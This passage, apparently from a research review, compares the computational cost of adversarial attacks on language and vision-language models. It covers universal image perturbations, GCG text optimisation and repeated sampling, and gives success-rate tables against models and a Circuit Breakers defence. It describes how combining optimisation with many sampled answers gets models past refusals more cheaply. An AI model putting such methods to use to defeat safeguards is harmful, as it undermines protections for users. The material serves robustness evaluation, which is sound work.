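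The original attack by Qi and colleagues runs for 5,000 steps with 8 target sentences per step, which takes 40,000 pairs of forward and backward passes. Li and colleagues ran this attack as a baseline for 2,000 steps, and their published algorithm draws one target per step. If they also used one target per step for the baseline, it took 2,000 pairs of passes. That is a twentieth of the original computation, although the step counts differ by a factor of 2.5.

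Step counts can understate the computation even more when an attack targets several models at once. In Schaeffer and colleagues' attacks on eight models, each step required passes through all eight.

Total compute also depends on how many requests each image serves. HKVE's reported 60% time saving compares single runs. If HKVE optimises a separate image for each request, 1,000 requests at 1,500 steps each require 1.5 million pairs, even with one target per step. The original attack requires 40,000 pairs to make one universal image.

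Published step counts range from under 500 to 5,000 partly because they measure different things. Schaeffer and colleagues' figure of under 500 is the number of steps the attacks took to succeed. The HKVE paper reports the number of steps after which success levelled off with a budget of 32/256. Cui and colleagues ran their own attack for 1,300 steps and Qi and colleagues' attack for 5,000, but these are run lengths and don't show how many steps either attack needed.

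The perturbation budget and the task also affect how many steps an attack needs. Schlarmann and colleagues limited pixel changes to 2/255 and required the model to output an exact string, and some of their attacks on an undefended LLaVA needed more than 500 steps.

The compute needed for a pass depends on the size of the model and the length of the input. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) uses a common approximation of two arithmetic operations per parameter and token for a forward pass and four for a backward pass. With the same input, a pass through a 13-billion-parameter model therefore takes nearly twice as much compute as one through a 7-billion-parameter model. The figure of four comes from training, where about half of the backward pass goes into computing gradients for the weights. An attack on the input doesn't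 need those gradients, so its backward pass can take only about as much compute as a forward pass.

Running time can differ from this estimate because some software does the same calculation faster. Li and colleagues report that their attention terms add less than 5% overhead to each step. But to read the attention weights, they had to turn off FlashAttention, which computes attention faster and which the ordinary attack can use. If they timed both attacks without it, the real difference in running time is larger than they report.

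### Optimising or asking again

An attacker with a fixed amount of computation can use it to run more optimisation steps or to generate more answers. Beyer and colleagues compared these options for text attacks and found that one GCG step takes as much computation as generating 92 further answers of 256 tokens. With the REINFORCE objective, one GCG step takes as much as generating 392 such answers.

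Drawing more answers also changed which models looked safest. These are success rates on 100 requests after 250 GCG steps:

| Model | One answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after a compliant opening | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, a defence | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when each model answers once, but less safe when each answers 50 times. Which ranking an evaluator should use depends on whether attackers can ask repeatedly.

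On Llama 3.1, sampling 50 answers to the plain request succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 37% for one answer after 250 GCG steps. Based on the relative compute figures above, the GCG run used as much computation as sampling about 23,000 answers. Optimisation still helped. GCG with 50 answers succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 65% for 1,000 answers to the plain request.

Combining the two worked best. For the same amount of computation, adding more samples raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points, and some combinations matched the original attacks with about a hundredth of the computation. Running time doesn't fall in proportion, because a model generates each answer one token at a time and uses its hardware well only when it processes many answers in parallel.

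Beyer and colleagues also found that GCG mainly reduced how often models refused. The share of non-refusals that were seriously harmful hardly changed during the search. Once a model has stopped refusing most of the time, sampling another answer may therefore be more effective than running another search step.

A PGD step on an image takes less computation than a GCG step because it doesn't test hundreds of candidates. Suppose LLaVA receives 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens. One forward and backward pass then takes 3,840 operations per parameter, by Beyer and colleagues' approximation. Generating another 256-token answer takes 512 operations per parameter, since the software can reuse its work on the prompt. An image step with one target therefore takes as much computation as 7.5 answers, compared with 92 for a GCG step.

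At that rate, Qi and colleagues' full run of 40,000 pairs uses as much compute as generating 300,000 answers, or 300 answers for each of 1,000 requests. A compute-matched test of a universal image could therefore sample about 300 extra answers per request with the unmodified image.

Beyer and colleagues' budget does not include the computation needed to judge answers. Including it would reduce the number of tries to about 150 if the judge is as large as the attacked model, because reading an answer would then take roughly as much computation as generating it. With that many tries, even a judge that rarely flags harmless answers would report false successes for many requests, so people would need to check the flagged answers before comparing the two methods.
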